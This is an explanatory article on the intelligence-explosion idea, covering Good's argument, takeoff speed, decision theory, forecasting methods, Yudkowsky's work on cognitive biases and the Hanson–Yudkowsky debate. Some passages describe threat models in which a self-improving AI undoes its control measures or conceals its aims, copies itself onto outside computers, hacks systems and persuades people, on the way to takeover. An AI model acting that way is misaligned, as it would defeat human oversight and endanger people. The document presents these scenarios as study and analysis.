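# Decision theory, cognitive biases and forecasting in the study of an intelligence explosion

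## What an intelligence explosion is, and why three disciplines were applied to it

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI improves AI, and each gain speeds up the next, until machines far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, named the idea in 1965. For decades afterwards, mostly essayists and science-fiction writers explored it.

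That changed after Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, at first to hasten the arrival of AI and soon to study its dangers. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and the university closed it in April 2024. No intelligence explosion had occurred that they could study, so researchers at both institutes borrowed methods from decision theory, the psychology of judgement and technological forecasting.

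AI agents now write code and run experiments at the companies that build them, while people still set the research priorities, according to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

### Good's argument

An early version of the idea appears in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). Good supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then one with that of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, far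 faster than any before it, and guessed 1978 as the date.

Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the argument in a more general form. The paragraph that later writers usually quote, among them Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, goes like this:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. (Definition.)
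2. People will build such a machine. (Assumption.)
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. (Assumption, though it sounds like a truism.)
4. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. (Follows from the definition and from counting design as intellectual work.)
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. (Needs a further assumption about how large each improvement is.)
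6. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". (Assumption, in the proviso.)

The argument does not show that anyone can build the machine. Good thought it "more probable than not" that it would be built within the twentieth century, in a passage that *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reproduces. In 1962, Good had allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would translate languages and write uninspired music at great speed but never design their own successors. He considered it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling.

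Treating design as purely intellectual work leaves out practical constraints. New chips need factories, and experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. An AI might avoid some of these constraints. In one scenario Yudkowsky describes, it rewrites its own software, or buys or steals time on other people's computers, so it needs no new factory at first. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, a recent restatement of Good's argument, states explicitly that the AI systems must be able to both design and build more capable ones.

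Whole industries build computers, so there is also the possibility that an AI could surpass every individual engineer and still add little to what all engineers achieve together. Yudkowsky sets out this objection and attributes it roughly to the economist Robin Hanson. Perhaps for this reason, *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom, 2011) uses a stricter definition, in which the process ends in systems that far surpass biological humanity as a whole and reaches them "fairly rapidly".

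The most disputed word is "unquestionably". Machines that design better machines do not have to produce an explosion. Suppose the first round of improvement is worth 1 unit and each round makes possible another that is *r* times as large. If *r* is one half, the gains are 1, ½, ¼ and so on, shrinking toward zero and never adding up to more than 2. If *r* is exactly 1, every round brings the same gain. If *r* is 1.1, the fiftieth round brings more than a hundred times the gain of the first. Good's premises do not specify *r*. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence yields a proportionate increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design. Whether that holds is an empirical question, and most of the later technical work on the subject is an attempt to answer it.

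Vinge thought Good had passed over the worst part of the docility problem. He wrote that a machine of this kind would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

### Acceleration, timing and speed

People often confuse the intelligence explosion with the broader idea that technological change as a whole is speeding up. In a 2007 essay on the blog of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky distinguished three claims that were all called the "singularity". "Accelerating change", which he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is the claim that technology speeds up its own progress along smooth curves, which forecasters can use to predict dates. The "event horizon", Vinge's idea, is the claim that nobody can say in detail what a mind smarter than their own will do. The intelligence explosion is the claim that, because intelligence produces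 technology, technology that can raise intelligence would create a feedback loop.

The strong versions of these ideas conflict, although the mild versions support one another. People who extend today's curve of computer hardware to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman AI, assume that superhuman designers would work at the same pace as human ones. Rapid growth also doesn't require superhuman designers. Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains, and concluded that it would double in size in a matter of months. Yudkowsky points out that nobody in that model is smarter than an existing human.

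When advanced AI will arrive is a separate question from how fast it will then improve. A forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability is called a timeline, and is best given as a probability distribution over years. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long it takes. A very fast takeoff is colloquially called a "hard takeoff". Someone might expect human-level AI in 2100 and a takeoff of one week, or human-level AI next year and a takeoff of thirty years. Vinge was definite about the timeline, writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He was vaguer about the takeoff, writing that the old rules would go "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

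The speed of an intelligence explosion depends not only on whether the loop sustains itself but also on how long each round of improvement takes, which might be hours for a change to a program and years for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942, though he says he isn't arguing by analogy. Each neutron in Fermi's pile led on average to 1.0006 new ones, just enough for the reaction to grow, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the neutrons released immediately by fission had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. People could notice and correct mistakes during a slow takeoff, but they would need to have any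 precautions ready before a fast one.

### Why the question was hard to study

Vinge wrote that he had "only analogies to point to" for what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence. The one he offered was the rise of humankind, which is a single case and came about through evolution rather than engineering.

Experiments were no help either. The programs of 2000 could not usefully do AI research, so nobody could measure how much a program gained by working on itself, and testing a machine that could do it well might have set off an intelligence explosion. Fermi could pull a neutron-absorbing rod out of his nuclear pile a few inches at a time because he understood uranium and neutrons well enough to know where the danger began. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that there was still no comparable understanding of how hard it is to improve a general AI by adding hardware or changing its algorithms.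 He also quoted Anders Sandberg of FHI, who had surveyed mathematical models of technological speed-up in 2010 and found a "notable lack" of any that described an intelligence explosion.

Those who raised the question of an intelligence explosion said that waiting for better data, as scientists ordinarily can, might be fatal, although they disagreed about why. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, while Vinge believed that the physical extinction of the human race was one possible result of building it.

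### Expected utility

Decision theory offers a way to compare choices before the evidence is in. The expected utility of an act is the value of each of its possible outcomes, weighted by its probability and added up:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *a* is the act, *o* runs over the possible outcomes, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome given the act, and U(*o*) is a number measuring how good that outcome is. The rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

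A town is deciding whether to build a flood wall. The wall costs 1 unit and a flood costs 1,000. Without the wall, the chance of a flood is 1%, so the expected utility is 0.01 × (−1,000) + 0.99 × 0 = −10. The wall halves that chance to 0.5%, but the town pays for it whether or not a flood comes, so the expected utility with the wall is 0.005 × (−1,001) + 0.995 × (−1) = −6. The town should build the wall, even though it makes no difference to whether there is a flood in 199 cases out of 200. If a flood cost only 100, the expected utility would be −1 without the wall and −1.5 with it, so the town should not build it.

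A large enough loss can thus justify acting on a small probability, which understandably appealed to people who thought everyone could die. But the answer depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the example of the flood that costs 1,000, if the wall cuts the chance only from 1% to 0.95%, the total with the wall is −10.5, worse than the −10 from doing nothing. A town can estimate such a difference from flood records, but nobody had records of how far a given precaution reduces the danger from self-improving AI.

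The same theory also served as a model of the machine itself. Yudkowsky treats a self-improving AI as an approximately rational agent that compares ways of improving itself and invests where the return is highest. Such an agent would also try to work around obstacles, so it might undo measures meant to control it, whereas a heap of uranium does not push the control rod back out.

### Forecasting by trend, expert opinion and similar cases

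One way to estimate the probabilities in the formula is to extend a trend. Vinge based his range of 2005 to 2030 largely on the steady growth of computing power, but predicting a date from that growth also requires an estimate of how much computing power is needed. He reports that at a workshop in August 1992, some participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the power of the human brain, while others thought the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66.

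Another source is expert opinion. At the same workshop, for example, most participants accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Pooling opinions cancels out errors that point in different directions, but not an error that everyone shares. These experts were also answering a question about hardware, which leaves open when anyone would write the software.

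The remaining method is to predict from the record of similar past cases, which forecasters call taking the outside view. To take the inside view is to predict from a causal account of the particular case. An engineer who adds up the time needed for the tunnels, track and stations of a new metro line, and arrives at five years, is taking the inside view. A colleague who looks up thirty earlier lines and finds that most took nine years is taking the outside view. The colleague's estimate will often be more accurate, because the record includes delays that nobody thought to put in the plan.

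Past cases are a poor guide when the new one differs from them in an important way. Each time Fermi's team drew the rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, and someone who knew only that record would have expected it to level off again. Fermi had a theory of the pile, and before the last pull he correctly announced that this time the count would keep climbing. There was no theory that good for an intelligence explosion. It was also unclear which past cases were comparable, since the invention of farming, the evolution of the human brain and the progress of chess programs lead to different predictions. The choice between the two views recurred throughout a 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and one chapter of the book they made from it is titled "The Weak Inside View".

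### Heuristics and biases

Every forecasting method relies on a person's judgement about which trend to extend, which experts to ask or which cases to call similar. Around 1970, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began the heuristics and biases programme, which uses experiments to document systematic errors in human judgement. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a bias is the predictable error that results from relying on it.

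Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the letter K appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most people said the first, but in ordinary text K is more often third. Words that begin with K are easier to recall, and people judged frequency by ease of recall. Because most people erred in the same direction, averaging their answers would not have corrected the error.

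Weather forecasters are partly protected from errors like this because they can check their forecasts against the next day's weather. A forecaster of superhuman AI may wait decades for a correction; it took sixteen years to show that Good's guess of 1978 was wrong. Meanwhile, the examples that come to mind most easily are films and novels about intelligent machines, which are no evidence of how often the events they depict happen.

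## Cognitive biases and judgement about AI, 2000 to 2009

On its early tax forms, the Singularity Institute gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". "Friendly" was Yudkowsky's word for an AI that would reliably act in people's interests. In July 2001 the institute began developing a programming language, Flare, to help with the work, but cancelled it in 2003. In April of that year, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them by writing a book on rationality.

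Yudkowsky later said that he had spent years trying to recruit other people, with little success, before he decided that he would have to teach them the basics first. He also thought that bad reasoning was a likely cause of disaster in an AI project. In a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that the danger comes from builders who wrongly believe they know how to make an AI friendly. Not knowing how isn't deadly in itself, he argued, if the builders know that they don't know.

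That chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. The book's contributor note gives Yudkowsky's main work as decision theory for agents that can rewrite themselves, with human rationality as a "secondary focus". His other chapter in the book, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), reviews several dozen psychology experiments run by other people, none of which was about AI. Yudkowsky draws some of the connections to AI himself, while other connections require further inference.

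### Misjudging what is likely

The letter K experiment showed that people judge frequency by ease of recall, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found in 1978 that people do the same with causes of death. Their subjects thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. In a follow-up study, the errors correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths.

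Yudkowsky expects people to underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody can recall one. He also cites research which found that people living on flood plains refuse even heavily subsidised insurance and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. By the same reasoning, a long run of minor AI failures might lead people to underestimate how serious a later one could be.

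Films can also distort people's judgement about AI. Tversky and Kahneman had subjects watch a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimates were 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65, although everyone knew that the number was irrelevant. Yudkowsky argues that if a random number has that much influence, a whole film must have more. He thinks people treat *The Terminator* as something that has happened once and could happen again, even though they don't believe it, and he calls this "generalization from fictional evidence". Availability might therefore lead someone to worry too little about extinction and too much about robots with guns, and we can't tell from the experiments which error is larger.

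Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easy to foresee. In 1975 Baruch Fischhoff gave students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He told each of four groups that a different outcome had occurred, told a fifth group nothing about the outcome, and asked everyone what probability they would have given each outcome beforehand. Each of the four groups assigned a substantially higher probability to the outcome it had been told than any other group did. The effect appeared whether or not the reported outcome was true (Fischhoff 2003, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of the original paper).

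A later experiment used a real lawsuit over a flood at a city drawbridge. Among subjects told only what the city had known in advance, 76% thought a flood too unlikely to need precautions. Among those also told that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent, as did 56% of a third group who knew about the flood but were told to avoid hindsight bias. Yudkowsky concludes that people underestimate how much it takes to prevent a disaster. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in the cold. To prevent this, engineers would have had to attend to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seal. Someone who thinks past accidents were obvious in advance may also expect obvious warning signs from dangerous AI.

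The best known of the experiments concerns Linda, whom Tversky and Kahneman described as 31, single, outspoken, a former philosophy student and an anti-nuclear demonstrator. They asked 88 undergraduates to rank eight statements about her by probability, and 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The probability of two things both being true is never more than the probability of either one:

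P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Professionals make the same mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy. At a forecasting congress, one group of analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a break in relations and a Russian invasion of Poland, and gave significantly higher probabilities.

A vivid story about the future of AI will therefore seem more probable than a vague one even when it is less probable. Yudkowsky applies this point to comforting stories as well as frightening ones. If a technology is safe only if A, B, C, D and E all hold, each extra condition sounds like added protection but is one more thing that can fail. People also tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one will. Seven independent events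 that each have a 90% probability will all occur only 48% of the time, while at least one of seven independent events that each have a 10% probability will occur 52% of the time.

### Misjudging what matters, and how much one knows

People who like a technology tend to think it both useful and safe. Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving subjects information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Subjects who learned that the benefits were high lowered their estimates of the risk, although they had learned nothing about risk. Those who learned that the risk was high lowered their estimates of the benefit. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people rely on a general feeling of good or bad when they lack the information to make a judgement. The effect was stronger when subjects were under time pressure.

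Yudkowsky gives himself as an example. When he began thinking about future technologies, he expected more good from AI than from anything else and felt "not the least anxiety" about it. After working through the details, he still ranked the benefits in much the same order, but his worries had reversed, and the most powerful technologies now seemed the most dangerous.

Scope neglect is a failure to care more when more is at stake. Researchers asked people how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop birds drowning in oil ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds a year were dying, another read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The usual explanation is that people put a price on how they feel about one oil-soaked bird. They might also have a fixed sum in mind for environmental causes, so their answers would be a poor measure of how much they value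 birds. But scope neglect also occurs when human lives are at stake. When researchers made the stated risk of death from drinking water 600 times greater, people offered only about four times as much to remove it. To someone who neglects scope, a disaster that kills everybody won't feel much worse than one that kills a hundred million people, and they may put no more effort into preventing it.

The evidence on overconfidence bears most directly on forecasting AI. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions, such as the number of eggs produced in the United States. About 20 of the 1,000 answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Specialists did no better in another study, which asked seven internationally known engineers for ranges that had an even chance of containing the height at which an embankment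 would collapse. None of their ranges contained the actual height. People also misjudge their own plans. In one study, only 45% of students finished a project by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting.

The order of the questions may be part of the problem. An expert who gives a best guess before a range tends to start from the guess and adjust too little, as the subjects did with the wheel of fortune. Yudkowsky notes that a major American study of reactor safety in 1975 used that order.

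He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, most probably in 2018, but by 2006 he called this "complete gibberish" because he could no longer think of any reason for having been so sure. He wasn't saying that the dates were too early or too late.

### Expecting a machine to think like a person

The companion chapter adds an error that has more to do with AI in particular. Anthropomorphism is the habit of expecting human traits in things that aren't human, and Yudkowsky traces it to evolution, roughly as follows:

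1. A complex organ or mental faculty needs many genes working together. If it needed ten, and each were present in half the population, only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole set.
2. Evolution can therefore build complex machinery only out of genes that nearly everyone already has, so all humans share the same basic mental equipment.
3. Every powerful intelligence that our ancestors met was another human, and they could predict it by imagining themselves in its place.
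4. An AI need not share that equipment, so the same method can give wrong answers about it.

Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds, with all humans inside one tiny dot. He writes that two AI designs might differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia. In a blog version of the argument, hosted on Read the Sequences, he compares having a word for AI to having a word for everything that isn't a duck.

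A 1996 study by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil provides evidence that people mistakenly humanise non-human minds without noticing. Their subjects said that God could attend to many things at once, yet when they retold stories about God, they described a being who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Barrett and Keil told another group similar stories about Uncomp, a superintelligent computer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. These subjects humanised Uncomp too, though less than the others had humanised God.

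Anthropomorphism can be harder to correct than to spot. Yudkowsky gives the example of old science fiction magazine covers that show an insect-like alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Told that a giant bug would presumably prefer other giant bugs, the artist might answer that advanced aliens would re-engineer themselves to like soft skin. But a creature that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. The artist has only found a new argument for the same anthropomorphic conclusion. People who expect any sufficiently clever AI to work out for itself that it should be kind may be doing the same.

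If the argument is right, human intuition is poor evidence about what an AI will do, but it doesn't follow that any particular AI will be alien. Today's language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, a source of resemblance to people that Yudkowsky didn't discuss in 2006. How far that resemblance extends from their words to their aims depends on those systems and can't be inferred from the size of the space of possible minds. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also warns against the opposite mistake of expecting an AI to behave like a runaway lawnmower. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that is neither humanlike nor crudely mechanical, and that would probably be indifferent to people.

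### Turning the list on the believers

Sceptics can use most of these findings against people who worry about AI. For example, a story of AI takeover is a conjunction of events, and if told well it will seem more likely than it is. Suppose a laboratory builds an AI that can improve itself, and the AI improves quickly, has aims its builders didn't intend, conceals them, copies itself onto outside computers and then designs a weapon nobody can stop. If each of these six steps has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 26% chance.

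The usual reply is that the story is only one example. Yudkowsky observes that human extinction in the next century is a disjunctive event, meaning it could happen in any of several ways, including some nobody has thought of. An AI that couldn't design a weapon might make money, break into computer systems or persuade people to help it. If four independent routes each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 76%.

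Adding routes helps less when they share steps. In the example, every route needs the first four steps, which together have a 41% chance. The total can't exceed that however many endings one adds, and with the four routes just described it is 31%. The routes may also not be independent, since a single good defence could block several of them. The main disagreement is then about the shared steps. A believer does better to argue that one of these is unnecessary, for instance that an AI could take over without improving quickly, than to list more ways for an AI to win.

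Other biases on the list can also affect believers. Like everyone else, they can be influenced by films and overconfident about their own arguments. The affect heuristic can also work in reverse, leading someone who has concluded that AI is dangerous to underestimate its benefits.

Yudkowsky spends a good part of the chapter on how learning about biases can make a person's judgement worse. He cites experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, who had students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The students spent more effort attacking arguments they disliked than arguments they liked, and reading a balanced set of arguments left them further apart than before. Those who knew more about politics showed these biases more strongly, since they knew more that they could use against opposing arguments. Yudkowsky warns that readers who learn about biases and look for them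 only in other people will likewise become slower to change their minds. In that case, he writes, "I have actually harmed you", and he says he avoids discussing overconfidence with anyone who hasn't heard the warning.

He advises looking for an opponent's factual errors first, and not discussing the opponent's psychology if there are none. For example, whether an AI would improve slowly or quickly is a technical question, and he complains that one writer treated the slow version as more mature than the fast one.

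Yudkowsky didn't always follow the advice. In the companion chapter, he describes early researchers who believed that a layered neural network would be intelligent if they trained it by backpropagation, a procedure that adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. He compares their wishful thinking to alchemy. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks trained by backpropagation. The early researchers may have been unable to explain why the method should work, but a belief held for poor reasons can still be true. He did better elsewhere in the chapter, where he worried that people would build AI by accumulating working algorithms without deeply understanding how the whole system worked.

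### How well the experiments have held up

Yudkowsky assured his readers that psychologists had already tested the obvious objections and that the results had held up. Many well-known findings in psychology have since failed to replicate. The findings he used have a mixed record, though a better one than these failures might suggest.

Hindsight bias has been the hardest to replicate. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), one of the failures, concludes that the original has low replicability. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists one attempt to repeat a related experiment from 1977, in which subjects judged the result of a scientific study. That attempt,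 with 608 participants, succeeded with an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. The bias is probably real, but it appears less reliably than the chapter implies.

Later studies largely support the affect heuristic. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated Finucane's experiment in two large studies and again found that people who saw more risk in a technology saw less benefit. They did not replicate one result, that telling subjects the benefits were low made them see more risk. This matters little for Yudkowsky's use of the finding, which concerns people who expect great benefits. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found the same link between risk and benefit whichever way they asked the question. Its strength varied with people's cognitive reflection, roughly the ability to stop and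 check a first impression.

Researchers disagree about what people's answers to the Linda problem mean. According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, about 80 to 90% of people chose the wrong option. When subjects instead rated each statement on a nine-point scale, 82% still made the error, according to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*. But *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy* points out that the subjects know little about Linda and the experimenters might know more. If so, a subject could reasonably take the mention of feminism as a hint about what she is like now. Lewinski (2015), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, offers other explanations based on the idea that people reason sensibly within the limits of their time and information.

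These defences are weaker for forecasts. A person who adds details to a story about AI in 2060 has no inside knowledge of 2060, so the details aren't hints. The point about hidden knowledge also doesn't fit another experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, in which students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of 125 students, 65% bet on a sequence that was identical to a shorter option except for one extra roll at the front. They had all the information needed to see that the shorter one was the better bet.

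### How the work spread

Hanson started the blog *Overcoming Bias* in November 2006, and Yudkowsky was soon posting there almost daily. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored it, according to the encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Hanson and Yudkowsky also debated the intelligence explosion on the blog in 2008. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched *LessWrong*, a community site where readers could publish their own posts, and moved his earlier posts there to start it off. He finished the main series, known as the Sequences, that April.

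The posts helped the institute recruit, as Yudkowsky had hoped in 2003 that the book would. Timelines records that the institute described *LessWrong* as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" (SIAI was the institute's initials) and said that many of its visiting fellows had first heard of the institute there. In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), the institute reported that Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality. In 2015, 333 of the posts came out as the book *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*.

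In the preface to *Rationality*, Yudkowsky says his largest mistake in writing the book was failing to see that the hard part of learning to think well is practising it, and that knowing the theory is not enough. He adds that he chose large, abstract problems as his examples, and that skills are harder to practise on remote ones. He says the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was correcting the mistake. CFAR, which took its name in 2012, teaches reasoning in workshops lasting about four days.

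### Whether training improves judgement

Alpert and Raiffa had already tried to reduce overconfidence. They tested a new group of people on one set of questions, told them their scores, explained the earlier results at length and gave them more questions. The share of true answers that fell outside the 98% ranges dropped from 34% to 19%, a large improvement but still more than nine times the 2% it should have been.

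Better evidence comes from a series of forecasting tournaments that the American intelligence agencies sponsored for four years from 2011. Teams from five universities gave probabilities for political and economic events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, trained some of its forecasters and left others untrained as a control group. It measured accuracy by the Brier score, where a lower average is better. In its simplest form, the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% therefore scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

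*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6 to 11% over the control group. If untrained forecasters averaged 0.20, trained ones would have averaged between about 0.18 and 0.19 (lower is better). The gain appeared in all four years, which is impressive for such a short course.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from learning about biases. *Better forecasting* describes two kinds of training. One covered base rates, statistical models and common biases, while the other taught people to work through scenarios, question their assumptions and make their probabilities add up to 100%. Both improved accuracy by around 10%. Training was also only one reason for the team's success. *Forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) lists three others: putting forecasters into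 teams and prediction markets, grouping the best of them together, and combining their forecasts by algorithm. The organisers could also score these forecasts during the tournament, because the events soon happened or failed to happen. Forecasters of superhuman AI get no such feedback, so the size of the gain may not carry over.

CFAR's results are harder to interpret. Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study* compares the answers that 135 people gave shortly before a workshop and about a year after it. They had become 0.24 standard deviations more conscientious and 0.17 less neurotic. The largest change was in their answers to CFAR's own question about whether their emotions helped or hindered them. The study had no control group, and people who pay for a self-improvement workshop may well improve without it.

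In 2012 CFAR ran a small randomised trial, in which it admitted some applicants at random and also surveyed those it turned away. A member of the control group later complained that CFAR had not reported the results. As part of the trial, CFAR tried to measure reasoning directly by interviewing applicants on intellectual topics before the workshops and grading what they said. The grades were unreliable and took a lot of work to produce, so CFAR didn't interview anyone again afterwards.

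## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008 on how to forecast self-improvement

In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on *Overcoming Bias* about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it overpowered everyone else. Yudkowsky called this "going FOOM". Hanson put the chance of it at less than 1% and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Both knew the research on overconfidence and believed that two rational people who exchange their reasons should end up agreeing, but they did not reach agreement themselves.

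*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprinted the posts as a book. Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed at the outset that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that some people should be working out how to make it friendly. Much of the argument was about how to forecast something so new. Hanson relied on models that economists had already applied to past growth. Yudkowsky thought those models described a world in which nobody could redesign the minds doing the inventing.

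### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson measured history by doubling time, the number of years the world economy takes to double in size. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in June 2008, he divided the past two million years into three eras. The forager population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million, doubling about every quarter of a million years. After some foragers took up farming about 10,000 years ago, the farming population doubled every 900 years. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Each change of era took much less time than the previous economy took to double.

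Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, had earlier fitted curves to estimates of world output over the same period. His preferred version has three modes of growth. For comparison, he added the growth of animal brains, which is measured in brain size rather than output.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings during the mode |
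|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 152 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | more than 9.2 |

The world economy has never doubled in as little as 6.3 years. In Hanson's fit, the change from farming to industry is slow and only half complete in 2020, so growth should keep rising towards that pace.

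To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about as much as each earlier mode had outpaced the one before. Dividing 6.3 years by the three speed-ups in the table gives a doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow 67-million-fold in a year. (The magazine article says "a week to a month", although the figures it gives, a 15-year doubling time and jumps of 60- to 250-fold, imply three weeks to three months.)

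In the article, Hanson estimated the date of the next change by counting how many times the economy had doubled in each era. By his count, it had doubled nine times under foraging, seven times under farming and ten times under industry, so the next change was overdue. If the industrial era lasted for 16 doublings, as the era of brain growth had, the change would come around 2075. Hanson thought the most likely cause was cheap computer emulations of human brains. Labour earns about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so a substitute for it would matter far more than a better factory.

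Three transitions are very few to extrapolate from, and the population figures for the earliest era are rough. Hanson checked his method by fitting the curves only to data from before 1900. One version predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold, but his preferred version predicted 22-fold. During the debate he put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half.

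The same history can also be read as one continuous acceleration. *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, lists successive doublings of output since the year 0, which took 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100 and 40. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy likewise describes an economy that has grown faster as it became larger. If growth speeds up continuously, further acceleration doesn't require a new growth mode, but the recent figures fit this reading poorly too, because output has taken longer to double since 1975. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one modeller concedes that the data are so bad that "fancy math" may add little to verbal argument.

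### Why Hanson expected the gains to spread

Hanson was therefore predicting a far larger upheaval than most economists would, but he doubted that one project would control it. He imagined a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help to improve one another and keeps them to itself until it can undercut most of the world's industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

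The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart saw earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, and he organised his team around the idea. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

Hanson argued that a good tool needs thousands of small improvements, that most of these come from the many people who build and use it, and that rivals copy them. The first successful form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, and humans left chimpanzees behind because useful genes can't easily cross between species. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a smaller lead, since neighbours could learn the new methods. Hanson expected AI to resemble farming and industry in this way. In a 2010 post he compared minds to cities,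 arguing that a city works well because countless details fit together, so no planner could use a brilliant theory to design one vastly better than the rest.

### Yudkowsky's feedback loop

Yudkowsky replied that the computer mouse had not made Engelbart any smarter, and that the outcome might have been different if it had raised his intelligence each time he used it.

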